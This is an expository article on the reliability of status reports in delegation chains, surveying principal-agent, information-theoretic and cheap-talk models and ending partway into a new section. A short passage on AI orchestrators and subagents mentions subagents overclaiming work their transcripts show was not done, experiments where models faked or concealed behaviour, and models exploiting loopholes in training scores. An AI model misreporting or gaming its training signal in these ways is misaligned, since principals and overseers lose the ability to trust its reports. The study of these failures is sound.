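# Delegation Chains and the Reliability of Status Reports in Hierarchies

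## Basic terms of delegation, reporting and checking

Delegation means giving another party a task, usually with some freedom to decide how to do it. Large organisations delegate in layers, so the people at the top seldom see the work and depend on reports from those below. Economists, psychologists and management researchers have long studied how far these reports can be trusted. Computer scientists now study this too, because AI systems have begun to delegate tasks to one another.

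Suppose a minister has promised a new computer system for driving licences and gives the job to a project director. The director gives a team leader one part of it, moving forty years of records into the new database, and the team leader gives that task to a worker. The minister later asks, "Is it done?" The question goes down the line to the worker, who tells the team leader that the transfer ran without errors, but that nobody has yet tried the records from before 1990, which are in a different format. The team leader writes to the director that the transfer works and some older records await testing. The director writes to the minister that the transfer is complete and testing is under way, and the minister takes this as a yes.

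Each handover in the story has a principal, who hands over a task and must judge how it went, and an agent, who does the task and knows more about it. These are roles in a handover, so one person can hold both. The team leader, for example, is the director's agent and the worker's principal. A series of such pairs is a delegation chain. Each agent sends the principal a status report, which is the agent's own account of what was done and how the work stands.

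### Hidden action and hidden information

In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) describes the case of one principal and one agent. The agent chooses an action that affects them both. The principal sets a payment rule in advance, based on what the principal will be able to observe. The problem is interesting only when the two know different things and chance affects the outcome. Without chance, the principal could infer the agent's action from the outcome. For example, if careful work always produced a clean database and careless work never did, the principal could tell from the database whether the agent had been careful.

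Arrow divided the difficulty into hidden action and hidden information. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, especially how much effort the agent makes. A patient cannot check whether a physician has been as diligent as possible, and shareholders cannot follow their managers' decisions in detail. With hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see the agent's action and still not know whether it was right. Arrow's example is a planned economy, where a factory's managers know its capacity better than the planners do and have a reason to understate it, since a low figure brings an easier target. Economists often call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from insurance that Arrow thought fitted only special cases. In the licence project, the hidden action is whether the worker looked through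 the error log, and the hidden information is the worker's knowledge that the older records have a different format.

The textbook solution to hidden action is to pay by results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work brings a two-in-three chance of gold worth $2,000 and a one-in-three chance of gold worth $500; slack work reverses the odds. A miner on a fixed wage gains nothing from effort, and the owner can expect $1,000 before wages. A $100 bonus for the $2,000 find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

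The scheme works because the owner can see the gold. If the owner learned of it only from the miner, the miner could earn the bonus by announcing a rich find without digging. A minister who promotes directors for projects reported as on time has much the same problem.

Adding layers compounds this problem, because the minister now judges a report about a report. Much of the director's work is finding out how things stand, so the director's checking becomes a hidden action too. If a report of "complete" turns out to be wrong, the minister cannot tell from the word alone whether the worker overstated, the team leader misunderstood or the director left something out. The people in the middle also have a stake in the answer, since a worker's delay makes the team leader late too. This shared interest allows collusion, in which a supervisor and a subordinate agree, openly or tacitly, to hide something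 from the level above. Layers also have a benefit, because a competent team leader catches mistakes that a minister would miss.

The task can also change as it passes down the chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from organisation theory for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that in a long chain, a wide zone lets a slight misunderstanding of the original intent spread from one agent to the next. A worker told to move the records may truthfully report having moved them, even though the minister wanted records that a police officer could search at the roadside.

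### Relay loss, honest error and strategic misreporting

Relay loss happens when information disappears or changes as people summarise a report and pass it on, without anyone intending to mislead. In the licence story, nobody lied, but each person shortened the message for a busier reader. The warning about the records from before 1990 was shortened at one step and left out at the next.

A report can also be wrong before anyone relays it, because the worker may sincerely believe that the transfer succeeded when it did not. Such honest errors are easy to make because judging the state of a large project takes expertise and is often subjective, as Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Brooks (1975) partly blamed vague milestones. Debugging is "99% complete" most of the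 time, and a manager can declare planning complete almost at will. It is much harder to be mistaken about whether a program passes all its test cases. Overconfidence also causes honest errors, and Tomašev and colleagues attribute it to current AI models as well.

Strategic misreporting means shading, omitting or inventing information because doing so benefits the reporter. The benefit need not be money. Arrow thought the economic models were too narrow on this point, since people also respond to reputation, professional ethics and the prospect of dismissal.

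*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (Snow and Keil, 2002) presents a probabilistic model of the last two causes. Snow and Keil called a manager's mistakes in judging status "error", the tendency to report a better status than the manager believes "bias", and the combined effect "distortion". They found that distortion could make reported status differ greatly from true status, and that the size of the difference depended heavily on bias. The model covers what a project manager perceives and then reports, so it does not include relay loss.

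Real cases do not always fit a single category. Brooks observed that nobody enjoys bearing bad news, so people soften it without really meaning to deceive. Psychologists call this reluctance the mum effect, and it falls somewhere between relay loss and strategic misreporting. A newsletter from the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's describes what software developers call a "green shift", in which written reports become more optimistic with every political filter they pass through (green being the usual colour for a project on track). A minister cannot tell from the colour alone which cause produced it.

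The remedy for an inaccurate report depends on its cause. To reduce relay loss, it helps to send the worker's own words up with the summary, or to remove a layer. Neither helps when the worker is sincerely mistaken. That worker needs a sharper milestone or a colleague to take a fresh look at the database, and threats of punishment do little because the worker believes the report. If the reporter stands to gain from a false answer, the principal has to change the incentive or find out the truth another way. Brooks thought sharp milestones would help here too, because people rarely lie about a milestone so clear that they cannot deceive themselves. This is a plausible judgement from a practitioner, but a large enough reward would presumably lead some people to lie anyway.

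Misreading why staff are guarded in their reports can make matters worse. Keil and colleagues interviewed 95 people about nine computer projects in one US state government, all subject to a state oversight board. On some projects, staff felt the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and became more guarded in their reports. The auditors took this as deceit or incompetence and increased their scrutiny.

The same interviews also show the difference between a false statement and an omission. The managers of one project reported unfinished work as complete and moved what remained into a "phase 2" and a "phase 3", out of the auditors' view. The auditors were unaware of this and gave that project's reports little scrutiny. On another project, managers and team members answered only the questions the auditors asked, which they called "self-censoring". On a third, managers met their deadlines by cutting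 functions from each release and did not explain the cuts in their status reports.

Either fault can have any of the three causes. The director's "complete" was a false statement that arose innocently from summarising, while the self-censoring team left things out on purpose. The two faults require different checks. Testing every sentence of a report against the facts will expose a false statement, but it won't reveal that an important fact is missing. To catch an omission, the checker needs an idea of what the report should contain, for example a fixed list of questions that every report must answer, such as which records nobody has tested yet.

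### The report, the record and the result

A minister who doubts the answer can examine the report, the record of the work or the result.

The report is the easiest to examine, and a careful reader can sometimes find problems from it alone. On one of the state projects, the auditors began asking many more questions after four monthly reports in which the totals did not agree and nobody had explained the delays. But a false report can be internally consistent, and a skilled writer will make sure it is.

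The record is the material produced in the course of the work, such as test logs, invoices, timesheets and emails. It can show whether anyone ran a test on the old records, but it is weaker evidence that the test was good. People who expect an inspection may also tidy the record beforehand.

The result is the database itself. An inspector can pull a hundred licences from before 1990 and see whether they open. This check comes closest to answering the minister's question, but it is a poorer guide to the worker's conduct, because good work sometimes fails through bad luck and careless work sometimes succeeds. Results may also come too late to be useful or be hard to judge. Tomašev and colleagues treat "verifiability", or how easily a result can be checked, as a basic property of any delegated task. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so the principal need not trust whoever produced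 it. Open-ended research has no such test, so it requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Much ordinary work is closer to research. As Arrow remarked, professors judge students, and superiors judge executives, on criteria that nobody could have written down in advance.

### Orchestrators, subagents and transcripts

Some delegation chains now consist partly or wholly of software. An AI agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. An agent that divides up a task and starts other agents to do the parts is an orchestrator. The agents it starts are its subagents, and they report back to it. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its actions and the results it received. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, illustrates the difference between report, transcript and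 outcome with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by reporting "Your flight has been booked". The transcript records the steps it took, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

AI agents therefore leave a fuller record than people do. A transcript can often show whether a subagent ran the test it reported running, whereas no office keeps a log of everything a clerk read and typed. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The orchestrator does not automatically see this record. As Rauba and colleagues explain, each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so what a subagent has read stays with the subagent unless it passes it on. The subagent usually does not pass on its reasoning either, and the explanation in its report is typically written afterwards. An orchestrator or a human could inspect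 the intermediate work, but doing so would reduce the savings from delegating.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent can misreport strategically, meaning because it has something to gain. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they acknowledge controlled experiments in which models faked or concealed their behaviour. They also warn that a model can learn to exploit loopholes in the score used to train it. Rauba and colleagues give the experimental evidence of deception more weight and use it as the basis of their case for applying principal-agent theory. The choice of remedy depends on the answer, for the same reasons as with people.

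### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model shows what follows if people behave as its author assumes, but not whether they do. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows the truth and can vary one condition at a time, which makes causes easier to identify. But the stakes are often small or imaginary. In several of the experiments that Keil and colleagues review, participants read about a hypothetical project in trouble and answered whether they would report the bad news. With AI agents, an experimenter can run the actual task many times and keep every transcript. Surveys and interviews reach people inside working organisations, but rely on them to admit when they have not been candid. Field studies that compare reports with an independent measurement can show how large the gap is, usually for things that can be counted or measured. An inquiry into a failure can follow a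 single warning up through every level of a real hierarchy, but inquiries rarely examine the chains that worked, so they are a poor guide to how often warnings get through.

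## Models of information lost in relaying

The simplest models of a delegation chain include only the information lost in relaying. They give a baseline for how much information a minister would lose even if no one distorted a report out of self-interest. The economists who first described the problem, in the 1960s, did not separate honest loss from self-interest as sharply.

### Filtering and control loss

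According to Mises Wire, the economist Gordon Tullock objected in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that the usual case for a tall bureaucracy leaves out whether each official has a reason to pass on the best summary. In that account, each rank picks out what matters from the rank below, until a president receives two pages distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. Tullock also wrote that error rises exponentially with the number of people in the chain, in a sentence that Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* quotes.

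Filtering can remove most of a report even when everyone judges well what to keep. If six officials in turn each pass on the most important half of what they receive, the person at the top gets one sixty-fourth of the original, under 2%, and cannot tell from the summary what the officials left out.

Downs's *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) argued that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level instead of correcting themselves. The people at the top then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. This argument rests partly on officials' self-interest, but Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), cited in the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999), also gave a version that does not. When many officials each condense a message before passing it on, the final message differs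 greatly in quality from the original.

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so if each loses the same share, the fraction surviving from top to bottom is *a*ⁿ⁻¹. With *a* = 0.9 and five levels, about 66% survives. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which the loss differs between layers. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker, then the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions.

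Control loss affects both the reports that go up a hierarchy and the instructions that come down. With each added level, the facts are retold once more before they reach the people at the top, whose instructions become less detailed and are relayed once more on the way down. Williamson argued that this happens even when subordinates fully share their superiors' goals, and that conflicting goals make it worse.

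Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. In his model, each manager supervises *s* people, and only a fraction *a* of each subordinate's work serves the manager's goals. Adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by *s* but their useful output by only *a* × *s*. In a firm with *n* levels, useful output per production worker therefore falls as *a*ⁿ⁻¹, while the wage bill per production worker, including managers' pay, stays roughly constant. At some size, another level costs more than it brings in.

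A hierarchy's depth also trades off against the number of people each manager supervises. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four levels if each supervises five. Managers with five subordinates have more time for each, so less should go wrong at each handover, but the chain has three handovers instead of two. If each handover preserves 85% of the information when managers supervise ten people, each must preserve about 90% when they supervise five for as much information to reach the top.

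Calvo and Wellisz (1978) objected that the limit on firm size depends on how supervision works, and disappears if employees cannot tell when they are being monitored. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that result because they consider its assumptions strained. The dispute matters less for status reports, because unannounced monitoring may make people work harder but does not stop a summary from losing detail.

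### The data processing inequality

Information theory offers a more general result. Let U be the true state of the licence database, X the team leader's report and Y the director's report to the minister. Suppose the director knows nothing about the database except what the team leader wrote. Then U → X → Y is what mathematicians call a Markov chain: once X is fixed, Y has no further connection with U. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, start from the standard inequality for such a chain:

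I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

Here I(U;X) is the mutual information between U and X, the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about U. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. In words, the director's report cannot contain more information about the database than the team leader's report, however clever the director is.

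The inequality permits a chain with no loss at all, since a director who forwards the team leader's message word for word loses nothing. A stronger version adds a contraction factor η, between 0 and 1, for each step:

I(U;Y) ≤ η × I(U;X)

The factor η depends only on how the step garbles messages, and the factors of successive steps multiply. For a step that reverses a yes/no answer with probability δ, η is (1 − 2δ)², so a 10% chance of reversal gives 0.64. In the equivalent interpretation described in *Comparison of Channels* (2016), such a step is no more informative than a messenger who delivers the answer correctly 64% of the time and otherwise delivers a blank page.

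For messages from a finite list, η is below 1 unless the receiver can always tell at least two of them apart. A distinction that is certain to survive every handover can pass through any number of layers, which is a formal reason for using a few standard phrases that nobody confuses.

### A status report passed up a chain

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, apply similar reasoning to chains of AI agents, although their definition of an agent is abstract enough to include people. The message is a yes/no answer. Its bias, μ, is 1 if the answer is always right and 0 if it is no better than a coin toss, so the probability of a right answer is (1 + μ)/2. If a handover reverses the answer with probability ε, its reliability γ is 1 − 2ε. An answer that starts with bias μ₀ and passes through L independent handovers, with no new evidence on the way, arrives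 with bias

μ = γᴸ × μ₀

The proof takes one line, because each handover multiplies the bias by γ. The theorem assumes a particular kind of noise, and Liu and colleagues tested their theory in simulations that make the same assumptions. Other researchers have measured the decay in chains of actual models.

Suppose a worker knows for certain whether a project is on track, and each layer above has a 10% chance of reversing the answer. Then γ is 0.8, and the answer is right with probability (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90 after one layer, (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.76 after three and (1 + 0.8⁵)/2 = 0.66 after five. If both answers were equally likely at the start, the worker held one bit of information. About 0.53 bits remain after one layer, 0.20 after three and 0.08 after five, so five layers remove more than nine-tenths of the information even though the answer is still right about two-thirds of the time.

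The chance that none of the five layers makes a mistake is 59%, and the other seven percentage points of accuracy come from mistakes that happen to cancel out. Williamson assumed that mistakes do not systematically cancel out, which is reasonable for a detailed instruction because later layers would not restore lost details by accident. The error rate also levels off at 50%, so Tullock's exponential describes the decay of the signal better than the growth of the error.

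Status reports often err in one direction, as when a summary omits a warning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects are truly red (in serious trouble), and four layers relay their reports to a minister. Each layer turns a red report green with probability 0.2 and never turns a green report red. A red report then reaches the minister still red with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the minister sees about 123 red reports, all correct, and 877 green ones. Of the green reports, 177, or 20%, are for red projects. A green report should therefore lower the minister's estimate of the chance of trouble only from 30% to 20%.

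A minister who knew that 41% of warnings get through the layers could correct the total by dividing 123 by 0.41, which gives the original 300. The minister still could not tell which green projects were in trouble. The rate at which warnings are lost also can't be worked out from the reports themselves, so someone would have to measure it by independently checking a sample of green projects.

Loss builds up differently when the message is a number, such as the days left until completion. Liu and colleagues show that if each handover adds an independent error that averages zero, the mean squared error grows linearly with the number of handovers. For example, if the worker's figure is exact and each of four handovers adds an error with a standard deviation of three days, the final error has a standard deviation of six days.

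Marris and Mueller (1980) argued against Williamson that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical, because a constant rate of garbling can damage only the information that is still intact. Their objection holds for facts that either survive or disappear, but if a figure drifts a little at every handover, its error can grow linearly.

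### When another layer helps

All these limits assume that each layer works only from the message sent by the layer below. A director who opens the database and tries some old licences has a second source of information about U, so the director's report can be better than the team leader's.

Shin (2026) argues in *The Reasoning Trap* that when AI agents debate a question by only reworking one another's outputs, and each round depends only on the round before, their expected information about the original evidence cannot rise. Giving them the evidence again removes that limit. In Shin's fact-checking tests, one debate procedure kept 88% of the accuracy of a baseline without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported the agents' statements fell by 43%. Checking only whether final answers were right would have missed most of this loss. A procedure that sent agents back to the evidence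 recovered 98% of the baseline support score.

Layers also let a hierarchy use more reports than one person can read. Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited reading capacity, no hierarchy can do better than sending every report to a single reader, because that reader could reproduce any summary the hierarchy would have made. But real readers have limits, and a language model that can take in W tokens (word fragments) can read at most W/m messages of m tokens each. Nautilus Institute notes that Downs made much the same point about officials, who can effectively hear from fewer people when the average message is longer. According to an Econlib post about experts inside organisations, a larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably, so in theory there is a best size.

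Pooling several reports can make up for some of the loss. Suppose 27 testers independently judge whether the database is ready, and each is right 60% of the time. Every handover has a 10% chance of reversing a verdict. One tester's verdict, relayed through three layers, arrives right about 55% of the time. Suppose instead that nine team leaders each take the majority verdict of three testers, three directors each take the majority of three team leaders, and the minister takes the majority of the directors. The minister is then right about 67% of the time. A minister with time to hear all 27 testers directly would be right about 80% of the time.

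The gain depends on the testers making different mistakes. Liu and colleagues express this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when errors within a group are independent and approaches 1 when everyone fails together. For groups of three, each layer multiplies a weak signal by about

α = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))

If α is above 1, a deep hierarchy makes weak reports more accurate, up to a ceiling. Otherwise, accuracy falls towards chance. In the testers' case, γ is 0.8 and ρ is 0, so α is 1.2 and the ceiling is about 94% accuracy. If ρ rises to 0.5, α falls to 1 and pooling no longer outweighs the loss. The testers' reports could easily be that correlated if they all rely on the same faulty script.

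Sending the same report by several routes can help too. Downs thought that duplicate channels and channels that bypass the middle ranks look inefficient but are necessary, because they let the top check how much the official channel distorts reports. Polyanskiy and Wu's results for networks limit how much information such channels can carry. The share of the source's information that reaches the top cannot exceed the probability that at least one unbroken path would remain if each relay were independently removed with probability 1 − η. With η at 0.64, a single chain of three relays can carry at most 26% of the information, and two separate chains of that length from the same worker can carry at most 46%. The second chain adds nothing if its members copy their reports from the first.

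Layers of oversight may also improve the work itself. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models overseers who can pay to investigate the person below them and then keep or dismiss that person. The principal sees only the outcome and the overseers' decisions. A single overseer is of limited use, but two or more can raise the agent's effort, because the second makes it more credible that the first will reward and punish the agent on the merits. This works only if the overseers must decide before the outcome is known. Otherwise they can base their decisions on the outcome, and none of them pays to investigate. The model isolates this benefit, leaving out control loss and collusion, which are two of the main drawbacks of layers.

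### Unequal and related losses

Assuming that every layer loses the same share of reports simplifies the arithmetic but understates the total loss when layers differ. In the example of the red projects, each of the four layers let through 80% of red reports, and 41% reached the minister. Suppose instead that three careful layers let through 95% and one careless layer lets through 35%. The average is still 80%, but only 30% of red reports reach the minister. An organisation that knew only its average loss per layer would therefore underestimate the total. It would gain most by fixing its worst layer.

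The rate of loss also depends on what people are passing on. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Survey data, by contrast, suggest that control based on measured output passes through several levels with little loss. Rates can also change over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulate an organisation in which the quality of communication changes, and conclude that every hierarchy eventually reaches a point where superiors lack the information even to diagnose what is wrong. A simulation can show that this collapse follows from the assumed dynamics, but it can't establish that it happens in every hierarchy.

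Assuming independence can also overstate the loss. Suppose one red project in five has a problem so technical that any manager would leave it out, and managers reliably pass on the rest. If each layer were tested separately on a fresh set of projects, it would drop 20% of red reports, as before. In the chain, however, the first layer removes all the technical cases and the later layers have nothing left to drop. The minister hears about 80% of the red projects instead of 41%, but never about a technical one. Distinguishing this chain from the earlier one requires following the same projects from the worker to the minister, because separate tests of each layer would give the same results for both.

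## Models of subordinates with a reason to shade their reports

A director who wants something from the minister has a reason to omit details selectively. Economists model this as a game in which each person says whatever serves them best and expects the others to do the same. The game is in equilibrium when nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour alone. In most of these models, the minister knows each subordinate's bias and allows for it, so the harm comes more from how little the minister can learn than from false beliefs.

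### What a biased subordinate can credibly report

Cheap talk consists of messages that the receiver cannot verify and that do not themselves reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the licence project is late and the minister must decide how many months to add to the deadline. Only the team leader knows how many months the work needs, and the minister considers every figure from zero to ten equally likely. The minister wants to grant exactly what the work needs, while the team leader would like one month more, to be safe. Each one's loss grows with the square of the difference between the extension granted and the one they want. The team leader's bias is therefore one month, or 0.1 on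 a scale where 1 stands for ten months.

The team leader cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the minister took it at face value, the team leader would add a month. If the minister then subtracted a month from every request, the team leader would add two. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

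With a bias of one month, the team leader's report can distinguish two ranges. The team leader says "short" if the work needs less than three months and "long" if it needs more. The minister grants the midpoint of the range, which is 1.5 months for "short" and 6.5 for "long". A team leader who needs exactly three months would like four, which is halfway between the two grants, and so is indifferent between the messages. One who needs less prefers 1.5 months and one who needs more prefers 6.5, so both tell the truth. Falsely saying "long" would add five months to the grant, when the team leader wants only one month more than the work needs.

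Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, derive the general rule from the same condition. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. Here the ranges are three and seven months long. A third range would not fit, because three ranges that grow by four months each take up more than twelve months, and there are only ten. In general, *j* messages are possible only if the bias is below

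1 / (2*j*(*j* − 1))

This gives a limit of 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. In the example, a team leader with a bias of 2.5 months or more can convey nothing, an outcome economists call babbling. Babbling is also an equilibrium at any smaller bias, because if the minister ignores all reports, the team leader has no reason to make them informative.

With no report, the minister would grant a five-month extension, with a root mean square error of 2.9 months. The two-message report cuts the error to 1.8 months. The average extension is five months in either case, so the team leader gains no extra time on average from the bias, and the report's vagueness makes both of them worse off.

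*Dysmemic Pressure* (McEntire, 2024) applies the model to status reports. An engineer who has learned that accurate reports bring unwanted attention, and that vague optimism satisfies the manager, ends up saying "on track" whatever the facts. McEntire treats this as babbling. The essay illustrates the idea with well-known corporate and engineering failures but does not test it. The model also predicts babbling only when the engineer's and manager's interests are far apart or the manager has stopped listening. If the engineer's bias is moderate, even a vague report should carry some information.

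A subordinate's bias can also depend on public news. Jain and Roy consider a regional manager who wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. A public forecast of strong demand therefore makes the manager's account of local conditions less credible. In their main example, the manager can make five distinctions after a forecast of weak demand and none after a forecast of strong demand. By analogy, the minister may learn least about a project just after announcing a larger budget for it.

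### A chain of biased intermediaries

Now suppose the team leader can reach the minister only through the director, who has no other information about the work. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains like this, in which every intermediary also wants to influence the final decision. Its simplest results concern pure-strategy equilibria, in which nobody randomises.

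A director who wants two months more than the work needs will report truthfully. On hearing "short", the director expects a need of 1.5 months and would like the minister to grant 3.5. Passing on "short" brings 1.5 months, which is two too few, while changing it to "long" brings 6.5, which is three too many. The director also passes on "long", since changing it would only shorten the extension. A director with a bias of three months would like 4.5 months on hearing "short". That is closer to 6.5 than to 1.5, so this director would report "long" every time. The minister foresees this, ignores the report and always grants five months. The director stops reporting truthfully once the bias exceeds 2.5 months.

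The first director has twice the team leader's bias but does no harm, because the team leader's report is already so coarse that any lie the director could tell would be bigger than the director wants.

In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each intermediary faces a separate test of this kind, and their order in the chain does not affect the results. Raising an intermediary's bias can only reduce the information that reaches the minister, and no intermediary can improve on what the team leader could have told the minister directly.

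Unlike relay loss, this effect does not grow with every handover. Ten directors in a row, each with a bias of two months, would pass the message on intact, but a single director with a bias of three months would block it. Shortening the chain therefore helps only if it removes that director.

A second channel can also help, as Downs thought, and in this model it can do so even when both channels are badly biased. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives an example with two intermediaries whose biases are 0.8, or eight months here. Either alone would block the message. If the team leader informs both and both report to the minister, the two-message report still gets through, because the minister can respond to conflicting reports by granting nothing, which both intermediaries would hate. This depends on the minister treating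 any disagreement as grounds for granting nothing. It also fails if the intermediaries agree to say "long" together, the sort of collusion the economist Jean Tirole modelled.

Ambrus and colleagues found that none of the simple rules holds in mixed equilibria, where an intermediary sometimes randomises. Suppose the team leader's bias is three months, too large for any direct report to be credible, and the director wants one month less than the work needs. The appendix's formulas give the following equilibrium:

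- The team leader says "short" if the work needs less than two months, and "long" otherwise.
- The director always passes on "short", but changes "long" to "short" 37.5% of the time.
- The minister grants four months for "short" and six for "long".

A team leader who needs exactly two months would like five, and so is indifferent between four and six. A director who hears "long" expects a need of six months but would also like five, and so is equally indifferent and willing to randomise. The minister's four months matches the average need behind a "short" report, because two-fifths of those reports are genuine, with an average need of one month, and three-fifths are altered, with an average need of six.

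The director helps by making the team leader more willing to report "short". If the minister heard the team leader directly, "short" would bring such a small extension that a team leader with this bias would never report it. The altered reports raise the extension to four months, which a team leader with little left to do can accept. The data processing inequality still holds, since the minister knows less than the director, but the director has learned something that the team leader would not have told the minister.

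The typical miss falls only slightly, from 2.9 months to 2.7. With this team leader, such an equilibrium exists only if the director wants between about 0.7 and 2 months less than the work needs, so a director who agreed completely with the minister would not help.

Ambrus and colleagues argue that the director does not have to randomise with exactly the right probability, which may seem an odd thing to do. If the others are slightly unsure of the director's bias, each possible director can have a definite preference, and the minister cannot predict which kind is in the post. Even so, the result is more useful as evidence that a biased intermediary can help than as guidance on whom to appoint.

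### Reports backed by evidence or by a prior commitment

In cheap talk models, the sender can neither prove a statement nor make a binding promise about how to report. Frechette (2017) uses these two features to distinguish cheap talk from two other kinds of models. In disclosure models, the sender has verifiable evidence but makes no commitment. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a reporting rule before learning the facts, but the receiver cannot verify the message.

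*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models with verifiable evidence as ones in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. A team leader who can prove a need for ten months will do so, and the minister infers that anyone who stays silent needs less. The team leader with the next greatest need then has a reason to show proof too, and so on, until the minister takes silence as a sign that the work needs no extension. This reasoning breaks down if the minister is unsure whether the team leader has any evidence to show.

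Commitment can help just as much. Vagueness reduces accuracy and gains the team leader no time on average, so a team leader who could commit in advance would choose to report the exact figure every time. McEntire suggests that formal metrics and dashboards work as such commitments. The minister could commit instead. Jain and Roy note that a cap on the expert's discretion works well when conflicts are small. In the example, the minister could promise to grant any request up to nine months. Most extensions would then be a month too long, but the typical miss would be 0.9 months, half of what it is with cheap talk.

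*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) applies commitment to a whole chain. Each agent, starting at the bottom, sees the rules chosen by those below and then commits to a rule for what to pass on. The agents then learn the facts and follow their rules. Intermediaries can conceal what they receive but cannot add to it.

Suppose 70 of 100 projects are ready to launch, and the minister will launch any project that is more than 60% likely to be ready. The team leader, who tests the projects, always wants a delay. If reporting directly to the minister, the team leader would recommend delay for all 30 unready projects and for 45 of the ready ones. A project recommended for delay then has a 60% chance of being ready, which is just low enough for the minister to delay it. The minister launches only the other 25 projects and does no better than by launching all 100 without asking.

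Adding a director between them can make the reports more informative, even if the director can only conceal information. Suppose the director is keener to launch than the minister and would launch a project with a 30% chance of being ready. The director would then suppress the team leader's weak warnings, so the team leader has to offer stronger ones and can recommend delay for only about 13 of the ready projects. The minister now launches 57 projects, all of them ready.

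If the two subordinates swap places, no useful information reaches the top. The one who always wants a delay now reports last and would blur any honest report until a recommendation to delay was only just credible. The one at the bottom, who is keen to launch, foresees this and reveals nothing, although some more informative reporting rules would have left both of them better off.

Mahzoon finds that this holds for chains of any length when there are two possible states and two possible actions. If everyone wants the action to match the facts and they differ only in how much proof they need, the minister learns everything. Once some agents want something else, the outcome depends on a few pivotal people and their positions. The minister does best to appoint a last intermediary, or "vice president", who leans the same way as the minister but more strongly.

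Order matters here, unlike in pure-strategy cheap talk, because the agents below can anticipate the vice president's preferences and must design their rules around them. This holds only if the rules are binding and known to everyone who has yet to act. If an official can quietly depart from the rule after seeing the facts, the official's reports are cheap talk again.

### Choosing who reports to whom

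A manager who cannot enforce reporting rules may still be able to decide who talks to whom. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) studies a manager who commits only to the communication network and relies on cheap talk within it. An intermediary in this model has their own information to combine with what others pass on, unlike the director in the cheap-talk chain.

In Migrow's simplest example, two experts each hold one piece of evidence. Suppose an unknown share of the database is faulty, with every share equally likely, and two testers each check one random record. The manager wants the share of the repair budget spent to match the share of the database that is faulty, and both testers want to spend more than the manager does, by the same amount.

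If the testers report separately, one who finds a sound record is tempted to call it faulty. When the manager believes both testers, each lie raises spending by 25 percentage points, and both stay honest only if their bias is at most 1/8, or 12.5 points. If the bias is larger than that but no more than 1/6, the manager can still rely on one of them.

Suppose instead that the first tester reports to the second, who tells the manager either that both records were sound or that at least one was faulty. The manager spends 25% of the budget in the first case and 62.5% in the second. A lie now raises spending by 37.5 percentage points, more than a moderately biased tester wants, so both stay honest up to a bias of 3/16. For biases between 1/8 and 3/16, the manager learns more from this chain than from hearing the testers separately. Below 1/8, separate reports are at least as good.

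With more employees, Migrow finds that the manager should divide them into groups with similar biases, each with a leader who collects the details and passes on a coarse summary. A single group is best if the employees' biases are close together and far enough from the manager's own preferences. An opposing effect is that employees who know less about their colleagues' findings are easier to keep honest. Still, a team leader in this model has a reason to withhold detail from the director even when the director has time to read it, because the workers might stop telling the team leader the truth if the director insisted on hearing everything.

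### Pay based on the boss's judgement

In the models so far, subordinates want a different decision from the one their superior would make. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that reports can be skewed even without this disagreement if pay depends on a supervisor's subjective assessment.

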